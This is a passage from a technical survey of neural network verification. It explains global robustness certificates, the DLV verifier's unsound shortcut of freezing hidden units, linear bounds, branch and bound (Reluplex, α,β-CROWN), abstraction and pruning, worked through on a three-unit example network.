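Abstaining makes a global guarantee possible. Leino and colleagues call a system globally robust if, for any two inputs within ε of each other, it either gives them the same class or abstains on at least one. A system that always abstains meets this definition, and so does one that certifies each answer at radius ε/2. In the second case, the midpoint between the two inputs lies in both certified balls, so if the system answers on both inputs, both answers match the class the network assigns to the midpoint. The chain from a to b must then cross a band at least ε wide where the system abstains. Ideally that band would contain no natural images, but the 18.6% above shows that it can contain many.

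*Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) uses the network's confidence to determine where robustness is required. Most classifiers convert their scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, and the largest of these is the confidence. Whenever the confidence at an input x is above a threshold κ, every input within ε of x must have the same class as x. To prove this, the method joins two copies of the network and searches for a pair of nearby inputs that violates the requirement. Verifiers cannot handle the conversion into confidence exactly, so the method approximates it with straight lines. The approximated confidence can be off by about 0.01 with two classes and about a third with five, which limits the method to tasks with few classes.

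They tested four small networks on tables of personal data. A network that rates credit risks had counterexamples at thresholds below 0.7, but was provably robust above 0.75. The other three were provably robust at thresholds above 0.5. This is less impressive for the two that predict income and bar exam results. They have only two classes, so their confidence is never below 0.5, and a threshold just above that excludes very few inputs. By the chain argument, the class can then hardly change with any continuous input, such as a test score.

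Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, argue that the 2024 requirement is often too strict. Suppose a network is 95% confident that an image shows a dog, and after a small change it is 60% confident that the image shows a cat. Under the 2024 definition, this is a failure, but a system that rejects answers below 80% confidence would not act on the second answer. Under their symmetric definition, a change of class is a failure only if the confidence is above the threshold at both inputs. For a system that abstains whenever its confidence is low, this is the same as the global robustness defined by Leino and colleagues.

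Their tool, TwoSafe, follows both inputs through the network together and keeps a separate bound on the difference between them. It can handle networks with 500 ReLU units, where the earlier tool ran out of memory. One such network recognises activities such as walking from 561 sensor values, each between −1 and 1. With changes of up to 0.001 per value, TwoSafe proved both definitions at every threshold from 0.6 up, within 13 seconds each. With changes of up to 0.01, the results depended on the threshold:

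| Threshold | 2024 definition | Symmetric definition |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | No result | Counterexample |
| 0.7 | No result | No result |
| 0.8 | No result | No result |
| 0.9 | No result | Proved |
| 0.99 | Proved | Proved |

Unlike any set of local certificates, these proofs cover every input in the permitted range, including inputs that nobody has collected. They do not show that a confident answer is right, and an attacker who changes the values by more than 0.01 can move the input from one confident region to another. The networks are also far smaller than a modern image classifier. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) adapts branch and bound to properties that compare two inputs, for the same purpose.

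A global robustness guarantee with a high confidence threshold can apply to no inputs at all. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025) searched for the lowest threshold at which networks built from logic gates are globally robust. On the income data, when each numerical feature could change by four or five steps, no valid input reached that threshold in any of the five networks, so all five satisfied the property trivially. A global proof is therefore informative only alongside the share of real inputs on which the network's confidence exceeds the threshold.

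## Assuming that only some hidden units matter

A certificate also depends on the proof covering every hidden unit that matters. One of the first verifiers for large networks did not ensure this, because it varied only a small selection of units and held the rest fixed.

*Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2016) presented the verifier DLV (Deep Learning Verification) and a theorem giving a condition under which its search is certain to find every class change in a region. Nobody can check that condition in practice, and the program takes several shortcuts that the theorem does not cover.

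### Regions, manipulations and ladders

Most verifiers describe the neighbourhood of an input as a set of pixel values. DLV can also describe it as a set of values in a hidden layer. In the three-unit network from the first section, the hidden layer has the values (5, 1, 0) at x = 0. A region around this point might contain every point with h1 between 4 and 6. The network is safe for a region if every point in the region leads to the same class.

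Huang and colleagues assume that a person would give everything in the region the same label, as others assume for a small ball around an image in pixel space. This is an odd assumption for a hidden layer, since nobody can look at a list of hidden values and say what it shows. They used hidden layers because they expected deeper layers to separate the classes more cleanly.

A region contains infinitely many points, so DLV explores it in steps:

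- A manipulation is a single step. It changes some of the values by fixed amounts, and the start and end points are opposite corners of a box.
- A ladder is a sequence of such steps that begins at the original point and stops when the next step would leave the region.
- The ladders have to branch at every point, so that together they follow every available manipulation, and their boxes have to cover the whole region.

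If the class never changes along any ladder, the network is "safe with respect to the manipulations". This is a weaker property than safety for the region because it covers only the points where the steps end. Theorem 1 states that if the whole region is safe, so are those points. Verification requires the converse. Theorem 2 states that if the class never changes along the ladders and every manipulation is minimal, then the class is the same throughout the region.

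A manipulation is minimal if no point between its two ends has a class that differs from both. In the three-unit network, a step from x = −6 to x = 2 is not minimal, because both ends are in class B but most of the points between them are in class A. A search that takes this step misses class A.

One way to guarantee minimal steps is to make them as small as possible. The pixels of a digital image have 256 levels, so nothing lies between one level and the next. But if each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image can go up one level, go down one level or stay the same, there are 3⁷⁸⁴ images to check, or about 10³⁷⁴. Larger steps require a proof that no image between them is classified differently, which is much the same problem as the original verification. Huang and colleagues say that computing minimal manipulations "is not practical".

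They describe their method as sound, and as complete if the manipulations are minimal. Here "sound" means that every adversarial example the search finds is real, and "complete" means that the search finds all of them. A verifier that issues certificates is sound only if the manipulations are minimal, because otherwise it can declare a false property proved.

### Refining the search layer by layer

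Since DLV cannot confirm that its steps are minimal, it repeats the search in one layer after another with finer steps. The region in each new layer must cover the previous region when mapped back, and the new steps must be fine enough that some sequence of them reproduces each step in the previous layer. If both conditions hold and the new layer is safe with respect to its steps, the previous layer is safe with respect to its own (Theorem 3). DLV continues until it finds a class change or reaches the output.

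To find the class of a point in a hidden layer, DLV searches for an input that produces that point, using Z3, a program that solves logical and arithmetic constraints. If Z3 finds one, DLV runs the network on it. If not, DLV discards the point.

Huang and colleagues demonstrate the refinement on a small network that decides whether a point in the plane lies above or below a curve. The network has two inputs and three hidden layers of 20 ReLU units each, and its accuracy is over 99%. They tested the region that extends by 1 in each direction from the input (3.59, 1.11). At the input layer, DLV checked the centre and eight points around it. All nine had the same class, although the class changes inside the region. DLV then varied two of the 20 units in the first hidden layer and mapped the resulting points back to the plane, where one had the other class.

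DLV would have given the wrong answer if it had stopped after the input layer. The second search succeeded, but a network with two inputs is an unusually easy case. The values of two units are usually enough to determine both inputs, as long as the units are on, so varying two units can reach any nearby point in the plane. Varying 150 units cannot reach every nearby image when the image has 784 pixels.

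### The shortcuts

The first hidden layer of Huang and colleagues' MNIST network has 21,632 units, far too many to vary in every combination. DLV therefore varies a limited number of units and holds the rest at their original values. It picks the units whose values lie furthest from the layer's average. In each later layer, it picks the most extreme of the units that receive input from a selected unit.

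Huang and colleagues reason that extreme values represent more explicit knowledge, so changing them is more likely to change the class. They also tried choosing units by their derivatives, which measure how strongly a unit affects later layers, but found this less effective in their experiments. Choosing units with extreme values is a sensible way to look for class changes, but it doesn't show that the other units can't cause one. A unit's effect on the class depends on how fast its value changes with the input and on the weights that lead out of it, and the rule ignores both.

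Even 150 units are too many to search together. In the image experiments, each unit could go up by 1, go down by 1 or stay the same, which gives 3¹⁵⁰ combinations, or about 4 × 10⁷¹. DLV therefore divides the selected units into groups, called features, and treats the features as independent. These experiments used 30 features of five units each. Each feature has 3⁵ = 243 combinations, so searching them separately takes 7,290 checks.

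Features in a neural network are not generally independent. Suppose that two units in different features both start at 0 and can rise to 1, and that the class changes when their sum exceeds 1.5. The class then changes only if both units are raised. DLV checks some combinations of features, because it also checks points as it moves from one feature to the next. But it keeps only one point per feature, so it finds this change only if it happens to keep the point where the first unit is raised. A multi-path version of the search tries the features in different orders. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, which samples the possible paths and is certain to find the best one only in the limit of infinitely many samples.

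DLV also relaxes the refinement between layers. Requiring the new steps to reproduce each old step exactly made them so small that the amount of computation became unacceptable. Huang and colleagues therefore accept a step if its end point falls inside the box between two neighbouring points in the new layer and those points are within a set precision of each other. A class change inside such a box can go unnoticed. The precision was 0.1 for the two-dimensional network and 1.0 for the image networks.

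None of these shortcuts causes false alarms, because DLV reports an adversarial example only after running the network on the actual image. Its reports that an input is safe need more support.

### A false certificate on the three-unit network

We can see the problem by applying the selection rule to the three-unit network at x = 0 with radius 1, letting one unit vary. (This is an illustration, not a run of DLV.) The units have the values 5, 1 and 0, which average 2. Their distances from the average are 3, 1 and 2, so the rule picks h1.

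For inputs from −1 to 1, h1 ranges from 4 to 6. With h3 frozen at 0, the score h1 − 2·h3 equals h1, so it stays at 4 or more and the point looks safe. But h3 switches on at x = 0.6, and the class flips at x = 17/19, or about 0.895. At x = 1, h1 is 6 and h3 is 4, so the score is −2 and the class is B. A certificate at radius 1 would be false, and running the network once at x = 1 would show this.

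At radius 0.5, interval bounds prove that h3 stays at 0, so a verifier can leave it out without losing the guarantee. The selection rule requires no such proof. It uses only the values at x = 0, which don't depend on the radius.

If two units could vary, the rule would add h3 and the search could find the change. But this works only because the network is so small. If we add ten units that have the value 0 at x = 0 and no effect on the score, the average falls to about 0.46 and h3 ties with them for last place. In a layer of ReLU outputs, the rule treats a unit that is about to switch on the same as one that will stay off, because both have the value 0.

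Mapping points back to inputs does not fix the error. The only input with h1 = 6 is x = 1, where h3 is 4, so no input produces the point (6, 1, 0). If DLV's rule for discarding such points were applied strictly here, it would remove every point except the original, and the check would pass because there were no other points left to test.

### What DLV found on images

On MNIST, DLV could vary at most 150 of the 21,632 units (0.7%) in the first hidden layer. For most images, it found a class change by changing 100 or fewer units, and for some, 30 or fewer. When Huang and colleagues allowed only 40 changes, DLV could work through to the output and report safety in every layer from the first hidden layer on.

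Those reports leave out the input layer. The search began in the first hidden layer, so "safe" describes a region of hidden values, not a ball of known radius in pixel space. The first layer applies 32 filters to each 3 × 3 patch of pixels, so a pixel away from the edge feeds into 9 × 32 = 288 units. Changing that pixel can move all 288, almost twice as many as DLV could vary. If the units that DLV did not vary stay fixed, the region excludes almost every change to a single pixel.

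For ImageNet, Huang and colleagues used VGG16, a network with 138 million parameters, and searched its second layer, which has 3,211,264 units. Their tool, DLV, changed the classification of one street sign image to "bird house" by changing 6,346 units. It reported another street sign image safe after varying 20,000 units, or 0.6% of the layer. Huang and colleagues suggest that changing the second image's class may take more complex manipulations of more units. On that reasonable reading, the search failed to find a misclassification but did not prove the image safe.

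The verdict can also change with the number of hidden units DLV is allowed to vary. DLV reported one CIFAR-10 image as safe at smaller limits, but with a limit of 145 first-layer units, it found an altered version that the network classified as a truck.

The largest experiment used 500 random MNIST test images and a single path through the features:

| Units DLV could vary | Share of the layer | Images with a class change found | Average L2 distance |
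|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.35% | 52.3% | 0.19 |
| 150 | 0.69% | 79% | 0.22 |
| 450 | 2.1% | 98% | 0.27 |

With 75 units, DLV found no class change for 47.7% of the images. With 450 units, it failed to find one for only 2%, so it must have found a change for at least 96% of the images that had seemed safe at 75. Finding no change with 75 units is therefore weak evidence that an image has no adversarial example nearby. The smaller searches may still have missed nothing in their own regions, because the region grows with the number of units and the new class changes may lie outside the old one.

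The same experiment included JSMA, an ordinary attack that changes the pixels with the most influence on the output. Depending on its settings, JSMA found class changes for 92% or 99% of the images, at an average L2 distance of 0.11. So for at least 39% of the images, JSMA found a class change when DLV with 75 units did not. Its changes were also smaller on average than the ones DLV did find.

A later comparison supports the same conclusion. In *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, Wu, Wicker and colleagues (2018) ran several tools on the first 1,000 MNIST test images with a ten-minute limit. The adversarial examples that DLV found differed from the originals in 13.0 pixels on average, compared with 7.1 for a standard attack by Carlini and Wagner and 6.1 for the group's newer tool. An exhaustive search of the pixels would also have found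 the closer examples, but it would probably have taken more than ten minutes.

### The defence and the objection

Huang and colleagues defend searching in steps by noting that digital images are discrete. This is a good argument at the input layer, where a step of one level skips no possible pixel value, but it does not justify steps of 1.0 in a hidden layer, where values are weighted sums of many pixels and can fall almost anywhere between the steps.

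Huang and colleagues' argument from scale was stronger at the time. Pulina and Tacchella's verifier had handled three hidden units. Reluplex, a 2017 verifier that encodes the whole network as constraints, had handled 300 ReLU units, and Huang and colleagues doubted that it could scale to practical networks. DLV ran on VGG16. But the two verifiers guarantee different things, since Reluplex accounts for all 300 units and DLV varied less than 1% of one layer. Huang and colleagues also concede that DLV's verification time grows exponentially with the number of features and is prohibitive for larger images.

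DLV's guarantee is relative to a given region and family of manipulations. A report of safety therefore need not cover changes outside the region, and freezing a hidden unit is just part of defining the region. This answers the objection that DLV's search leaves things out. However, while an engineer can understand a region such as "every pixel changes by at most two levels" and judge whether it covers the changes that matter, nobody can do that for a region in which 150 hidden units vary and 21,482 do not. Even within the region, the guarantee holds only if the steps are minimal and the features are independent.

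Goodfellow and Papernot objected that an attacker could use a unit that the verifier had assumed to be irrelevant. Huang and colleagues claim only that the selected units are more likely to change the class, not that the units they hold fixed are irrelevant. But the objection is right that an absolute guarantee would have to rule out attacks through those other units. If anything, it understates the problem, because an attacker does not have to seek them out. Changing a few pixels changes the values of hundreds of units at once, most of them probably outside the selection.

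### Searching the pixels instead

The group's next verifiers searched the input and dropped the selection of hidden units. In *Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2017) use only the network's outputs. They search a grid of possible images as a game in which one player chooses a part of the image and the other changes pixels there. To rule out class changes between grid points, they use a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast the network's confidence can change. This replaces the requirement that steps be minimal with a condition on the size of the grid.

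The first version of that condition had two gaps. It relied on the smallest difference in confidence between any two inputs of different classes, which has no positive lower bound for a continuous network because inputs on either side of a class boundary can be arbitrarily close. The balls around its grid points were also too small to reach the middle of a grid cell in two or more dimensions.

Wu and colleagues closed both gaps in the tool DeepGame. Let τ be the spacing of the grid and n the number of input values. Under the L2 norm, the diagonal of a grid cell is d = √n · τ, so every input lies within d/2 of a grid point. Let g be the margin over the closest rival at a grid point, measured in confidence. If class c's confidence changes by at most ħ꜀ per unit of distance, and the predicted class is j, the condition at each grid point is

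d ≤ 2g / (ħⱼ + ħ꜀), for the rival class c with the largest ħ꜀

The class then cannot change within d/2 of the grid point. If the condition holds at every grid point, the nearest class change anywhere is at most d/2 closer than the nearest one on the grid.

The same reasoning catches the error in the three-unit network, using scores in place of confidences and the Lipschitz bound of 19 from the run-time check. The grid points are 0.25 apart, from −1 to 1. At x = 1 the class is B, so the search finds a class change there. At x = 0.75 the score is 2.75, so the class cannot change within 2.75/19, or about 0.145, which is more than half the spacing. The other grid points in class A have higher scores, so the class cannot change within half the spacing of them either. The nearest class change must therefore lie between 0.875 and 1, and the true value is 0.895. This works without checking whether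 h3 matters, because the constant 19 already accounts for the steep slope that h3 causes.

DeepGame also divides an image into features, but these are groups of pixels that together cover the whole image. The players can alter several of them in the search for the nearest class change. The guarantee is valid only if the Lipschitz constant used is a true upper bound. Wu and colleagues assume that one is available and refer to other tools for estimating it.

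Covering every pixel requires a very large number of points. The grid in the example has nine, but the same spacing and range in 784 dimensions gives 9⁷⁸⁴. Wicker and colleagues estimated that their game has roughly 1000²⁰ states even for small images. On one MNIST image, DeepGame proved that the class is constant within an L2 distance of 0.012, while the nearest adversarial example it had found was at 2.84. The proved radius allows one pixel to change by about three levels out of 255. DLV had appeared to verify far larger networks, but once the group's method had to account for every input value, it proved nothing beyond this radius on that image.

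In their later survey, Huang and colleagues still describe DLV as guaranteed to find a misclassification if one exists. They add that later work shows how a Lipschitz constant can guarantee minimal manipulations. This guarantee holds for a fine enough grid over the pixels, but it does not validate DLV's earlier reports of safety, which came from steps of 1.0 in a few selected hidden units.

*Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018) presents DeepGO, another tool from the group. DeepGO uses Lipschitz constants to compute upper and lower bounds on a network's output over a set of inputs. The survey notes that it can handle large networks but only a limited number of varying input values, so an engineer must often hold most of the pixels fixed. This is still a severe restriction, but the engineer can list in the certificate exactly which pixels may change,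 so readers can see what attacks it leaves out.

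## Leaving hidden units out without losing the guarantee

DLV held most hidden units at their original values without proving that they would stay there, so a bad selection could produce a false certificate. Later verifiers also treat units differently, dropping some, approximating others and examining a few in detail. Such a shortcut is sound if picking the wrong units can only slow the verifier or keep it from reaching an answer, but cannot make a false property look proved.

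### Units that never switch

For a ReLU unit with output h = max(0, z), a verifier first computes a lower bound l and an upper bound u on z over the whole ball. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, distinguish three cases:

- If l ≥ 0, the unit is always on, and h = z.
- If u ≤ 0, the unit is always off, and h = 0.
- If l < 0 < u, the unit may switch inside the ball, and the verifier treats it as unstable.

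A unit is stable if it is always on or always off throughout the ball. The verifier can replace an always-on unit with z and an always-off unit with 0. These replacements are exact everywhere in the ball, so a verifier can drop h3 from the three-unit network at radius 0.5.

The bounds must be valid, but they do not have to be tight. Bounds that are too wide may make a stable unit look unstable, which gives the verifier unnecessary work, but they never make an unstable unit look stable. On MNIST networks, Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, found that simple interval bounds overestimated the number of unstable units in the third layer by 128.5%, and an improved version by less than 36.8%.

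The number of unstable units depends on the ball as well as the network. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* reports tests on networks with 2,068 ReLU units in total. The average number of unstable units rose from 17 in the tests that allowed the fewest input values to change to 406 in those that allowed the most.

### Straight lines around a bend

At radius 0.85, h3 is unstable because its sum runs from −14.5 to 2.5. So h3 lies between 0 and 2.5, and h1 lies between 4.15 and 5.85. Interval bounds then give only s ≥ 4.15 − 2 × 2.5 = −0.85, which does not certify class A.

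A tighter method uses the shape of the ReLU function. Its graph is flat up to zero and then rises, so the straight line that joins its two ends lies on or above it everywhere between l and u:

h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

For h3 this gives h3 ≤ 1.4706x + 1.25. Substituting the line into the score gives

s ≥ (x + 5) − 2(1.4706x + 1.25) = 2.5 − 1.9412x

This is lowest at x = 0.85, where it equals 0.85. The score is therefore positive throughout the ball, and the verifier has certified class A without examining the two states of h3 separately.

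The score falls as h3 rises, so the proof needs an upper line for h3. For a unit that raises the score, the verifier needs a lower line, and h ≥ αz is valid for every α from 0 to 1. A poor choice of α within that range weakens the bound but doesn't make it false. The verifier α,β-CROWN adjusts α for each unit to get the best bound it can.

The table compares the lowest score each method allows with the true lowest score. The last column shows the result of holding h3 at its value at x = 0.

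| Radius | Intervals | Straight lines | True lowest score | h3 held at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.85 | −0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 4.15 |
| 1 | −4 | −2 | −2 | 4 |

Intervals and lines never give a lower bound above the true minimum. Holding h3 at 0 gives a bound that is too high at radius 0.85, where the conclusion is still right, and at radius 1, where it is wrong. The lines are exact here because the network has one input and one unstable unit. With thousands of unstable units, the gaps between the lines and the true curves add up, and the bound can fall below zero even if the predicted class never changes within the radius.

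### Splitting on one unit at a time

At radius 1, interval bounds put s between −4 and 6, which doesn't settle whether s can be negative. A verifier can then treat the cases where h3 is off and on separately. When h3 is off, s = x + 5, which is at least 4, but when it is on, s = 17 − 19x, which falls to −2 at x = 1. Running the network at x = 1 confirms the counterexample.

Suppose the verifier instead splits on h1, the unit DLV's rule would pick. This unit switches at x = −5, far outside the ball, so one half of the split is empty and the other is the whole ball, with s still between −4 and 6. The split therefore gains nothing, and the verifier must still deal with h3.

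The verifier can split on any unit without risking a false proof, because the two halves together cover the ball and it has to settle both. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) states that, for a single split, the original problem has no counterexample only if neither case contains one. Branch and bound is complete because, once the verifier has split on every unstable unit, the network is linear on each piece and the verifier can find the lowest score there exactly.

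Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed in *Reluplex* that a verifier can often avoid most of the splits. Their program represents each ReLU unit by two variables, z and h, and temporarily allows h to differ from max(0, z). To correct a difference, it adjusts one of the variables and then fixes any other constraints the adjustment has violated. It splits on a unit only after correcting that unit five times. The program also keeps tightening its bounds, and splitting on about 10% of the units was often enough to show that all the others were stable.

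Reluplex was tested on ACAS Xu, a prototype system that tells unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. It uses 45 networks, each with five inputs and 300 ReLU units, which allow up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) combinations of on and off. Each network scores five possible pieces of advice, and the lowest score wins. One property was that the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved this for 41 of the 45 networks with about 1.5 million splits in total, and ran out of time on the other four.

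Unlike DLV, Reluplex leaves no gaps between points, although its proof of soundness assumes exact arithmetic. This coverage takes computing time, which can rise steeply with the radius. For one ACAS Xu input, proving robustness took 6 seconds at radius 0.01 and 14,560 seconds at radius 0.1.

The α,β-CROWN verifier splits in the same way but bounds each piece with straight lines, which a graphics processor can compute quickly. Earlier versions of this method could not fully use the information in a split. For example, x is at least 0.6 in the half where h3 is on. If a verifier computes the maximum of 17 − 19x at radius 1 without this constraint, the range still includes x = −1 and the result is 36.

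Wang and colleagues fix this by adding a multiple of the split condition. Since 10x − 6 is never negative in this half, 17 − 19x + β(10x − 6) is a valid upper bound for any β ≥ 0. With β = 1.9, the terms in x cancel and leave 5.6, the true maximum. With β = 1, the bound is 20, loose but still valid. The verifier searches for good values of β as it does for α. On standard CIFAR-10 tests, this made branch and bound up to a thousand times faster than with conventional linear-programming software. If the verifier has to stop early, the lowest bound over all the pieces is still valid for the whole ball.

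### How much the choice of unit matters

A good first split can settle other units as well. *Learning to Split* (Swisa and Katz, 2025) gives an example with inputs x₁ from −1 to 1 and x₂ from 0 to 1, and two hidden units, ReLU(2x₁) and ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Splitting on the first unit gives a half where x₁ ≤ 0. Since x₂ is never negative, the second unit must be off there too, and the verifier does not need to split that half again. Splitting on the second unit first leaves a half where x₁ ≤ x₂, which does not determine the first unit's state, so the verifier has to split again.

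Swisa and Katz compared four rules for choosing which unit to split, running each in the verifier Marabou with a one-hour limit per problem. Three were existing rules. The fourth was a small neural network that they trained on earlier problems, first to imitate the other rules and then to improve on them. All four made the first three splits in the same way.

| Rule | Timeouts on 170 ACAS Xu safety problems | Timeouts on 2,970 robustness problems |
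|---|---|---|
| Learned | 23 | 122 |
| BaBSR (estimated gain in the bounds) | 25 | 176 |
| Polarity (bounds balanced around zero) | 27 | 144 |
| Pseudo-Impact (effect of past splits) | 63 | 563 |

The worst rule for ordering the splits left more than four times as many robustness problems unsolved as the best. The learned rule is a network that nobody has verified, but this does not endanger the proofs, because the rule decides only the order of the splits. It took about two hours to train for each set of problems, so it is mainly useful to engineers with many questions about the same networks.

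Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, choose which unit to split by testing 10 or 15 candidates. The verifier simulates splitting each one, then splitting each half again, and measures the progress. In Marabou, the measure is the number of other units that become stable, and the score favours even splits. A split that stabilises *a* units in one half and *b* in the other scores *ab*/(*a* + *b* + 1), so five in each half scores 2.3, while nine and one scores 0.8.

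This takes time, so the verifier does it only for the first few levels of splits. On one hard problem, the new rule cut Marabou's running time from 538 seconds to 66, but on an easy one it raised the time from 0.2 seconds to 2.5. The gains in α,β-CROWN were smaller, perhaps because that verifier already simulated one split ahead. On six image classifiers, average times on the problems that needed splitting fell by about 15% to 24%, and the new rule solved only two more problems in all. A better order of splits helps, but these results give little reason to expect it to greatly extend what the best verifiers can prove.

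### Merging and freezing units

A verifier can also analyse a smaller network in place of the original. *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz, 2019) builds the smaller network so that its output is never below the original's. If the smaller network's output never exceeds a limit, neither does the original's. For robustness, the output can be a rival class's score minus the predicted class's score, with a limit of zero.

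The construction has two steps:

1. A unit may raise the output through one connection and lower it through another. The program replaces each such unit with up to four copies that share its outgoing connections between them, so that each copy affects the output in only one direction. The network still computes the same function.
2. The program merges pairs of units of the same type in the same layer. If both raise the output, the merged unit takes the larger of their two weights on each incoming connection and the sum of their weights on each outgoing one. If both lower the output, it takes the smaller incoming weights.

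For example, ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂) and ReLU(4x₁ − x₂) merge into ReLU(4x₁ − x₂). At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the original units equal 1 and 4, and the merged unit replaces both values with 4. The merged unit is at least as large as each original as long as x₁ and x₂ are not negative, which is always true if they come from earlier ReLU units.

The smaller network may break the limit even though the original does not, so the program runs the original on any counterexample it finds. If the original stays within the limit, the program separates some of the merged units and tries again. In the worst case, it ends up with the original network. *Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning* (2022) gives an example in which the original outputs −6 for one input and the merged network outputs 6. Separating some of the units lowers the merged network's output to 1, so that input would no longer be a counterexample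 if the limit were 2.

Elboher and colleagues choose which pair to merge by a rule of thumb, preferring units with similar incoming weights. A poor choice makes the estimate coarser and leads to more rounds of separation. The two units must be of the same type, however, because the proof depends on it.

Merging had mixed effects on solving time in tests with the verifier Marabou. On 90 ACAS Xu safety problems with a 20-hour limit, Marabou solved 35 alone and 58 with merging. On 900 robustness problems, it solved 893 alone but only 805 with merging. On the 805 problems that both versions solved, merging cut the median time from 15 seconds to 0.026 seconds.

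*Abstraction and Refinement* (Liu, Xing and colleagues, 2022) adds an operation called Freeze, which replaces a unit with a constant. DLV did this too, but it used the unit's original value, while Freeze uses a proven bound. In the three-unit network, h3 lowers the score, so a safe lower bound on the score requires freezing h3 at its highest possible value. At radius 0.7 that value is 1, so the score becomes x + 3, which is at least 2.3, and class A is certified. At radius 1 the value is 4 and the score becomes x − 3, so the verifier cannot certify anything.

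Freezing can lose less accuracy than merging. In one example by Liu and colleagues, the original network outputs 5, the merged network 15 and the frozen network 7. Their tool, NARv, uses both operations and was 12 to 27 times faster than Elboher and colleagues' program. If NARv undid merges and freezes in an arbitrary order, the smaller network might no longer over-estimate the original, which would break the guarantee. NARv therefore records which steps depend on which and undoes them only in an order those dependencies allow.

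Another approach, in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025), merges units with similar bounds. It calculates a range for the next layer that is certain to contain the original network's values, so a guarantee proved for the merged network also holds for the original.

### Certificates for a pruned network

Engineers often prune a network, removing units or connections that contribute little, to save memory and computing time. The smaller network is also easier to verify. But pruning is meant to preserve accuracy on typical inputs, which does not guarantee that the pruned network is a safe over-estimate of the original.

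Xiao and colleagues replace a unit with zero if it is on for less than 10% of the training images, and with its pre-activation z if it is off for less than 10% of them. On MNIST at radius 0.1, this pruning raised the share of test images that they could prove robust from 89.13% to 91.58% and nearly halved the average solving time, while test accuracy fell by 0.05 percentage points. They report both the accuracy and the proofs for the pruned network, and the certificates do not apply to the original network.

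If the training inputs for the three-unit network are spread evenly from −1 to 0.75, h3 is on for 8.6% of them, and the rule removes it. The pruned network has the score x + 5 and provably assigns class A to every input within 1 of zero, but the original network assigns class B to x = 1.

A further proof can transfer the pruned network's certificate to the original network. If the two networks' margins differ by at most δ everywhere in the ball, and the pruned network's margin is always greater than δ there, the original's margin is positive too. Here the difference is 2·h3. At radius 0.7 the difference is at most 2 and the pruned score is at least 4.3, so the certificate carries over. At radius 1 the difference can reach 8 and the pruned score may be as low as 4, so this proof fails. If bounds show that every pruned unit is stable throughout the ball, in the state the pruning assumed, the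 two networks are identical there and δ is zero.

Bounding the difference between the pruned and original networks means analysing the original as well, which may take as much work as verifying it directly. The simplest solution is to deploy the pruned network.

### Tests that switch on every unit

Unit coverage is the share of a neural network's hidden units that at least one test input switches on. It is the equivalent of measuring how much of a program's code its tests have run. High coverage may help testers find errors in parts of the network that other tests never reach, but it does not support a certificate.

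Two tests on the three-unit network show this. At x = 0, h1 and h2 are on and h3 is off. At x = 0.7, all three are on, and the score is 5.7 − 2 = 3.7. Both inputs are in class A, every unit has been on at least once, and h3 has been in both states. But x = 1 is in class B, even though the same units are on there as at x = 0.7. Testing one input for each combination of on and off units leaves the other inputs with that combination untested.

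To turn such tests into a proof, a verifier would have to find the lowest score over all inputs that share each combination and show that the combinations together cover the ball, which is what splitting does. Adding more tests would not prove the result. Katz and colleagues note that earlier certification work on collision avoidance used 1.5 million simulated encounters, and that even that many cannot rule out faults in a network with continuous inputs.

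### Making a network easier or harder to verify

Since unstable units cause most of the work, engineers can train a network to have fewer of them. Xiao and colleagues add a penalty to the training objective for each unit:

−tanh(1 + u·l)

The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1. If a unit is stable, u and l have the same sign, so their product is positive and the penalty is close to −1. If the unit is clearly unstable, the product is negative and the penalty approaches 1. For h3, the product is 11 at radius 0.5 and −36.25 at radius 0.85. Training reduces the total penalty by pushing the units' ranges away from zero.

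On MNIST at radius 0.1, a strong penalty cut the number of unstable units to 16% of the original and made verification 65 times faster, but lowered test accuracy by one percentage point. Weaker penalties lowered accuracy by less than half a point and made verification 4 to 13 times faster at the three radii tested.

The results were more mixed on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The verifier could prove 20.27% of images robust within two minutes each, up from 7.09%, but accuracy fell from 50.69% to 40.45% on unaltered images and from 31.28% to 26.78% under attack. The second network was probably less robust than the first, even though the verifier could prove robustness for more images.

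It is also possible to make stable units unstable without changing the function that the network computes. A benchmark called ReluSplitter does this, as described by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* and by Ladner and colleagues a year later. For example, in the three-unit network, we can replace the input x to h1 with ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which always equals x. The score stays the same for every input, but the network now has two extra units, both unstable in every ball around zero.

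As *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) points out, altering the network this way makes the verification problem harder while preserving the correct answer. If a verifier proves a property of the original network but times out on the altered one, the timeout is due only to how the network is written. If it reports a proof for one and a counterexample for the other, at least one result is wrong.

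## Activation patterns in place of a ball

A certificate can cover an activation pattern instead of a ball. An activation pattern is the set of hidden units that are on and the set that are off, and the certificate covers every input that produces that pattern, however far apart those inputs are. A verifier that splits on a hidden unit divides inputs in the same way, handling those that switch the unit on separately from those that leave it off. Geng and colleagues proposed certifying activation patterns in 2022, after finding that verified balls around MNIST training images contain none of the test images.

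### What a pattern certificate proves

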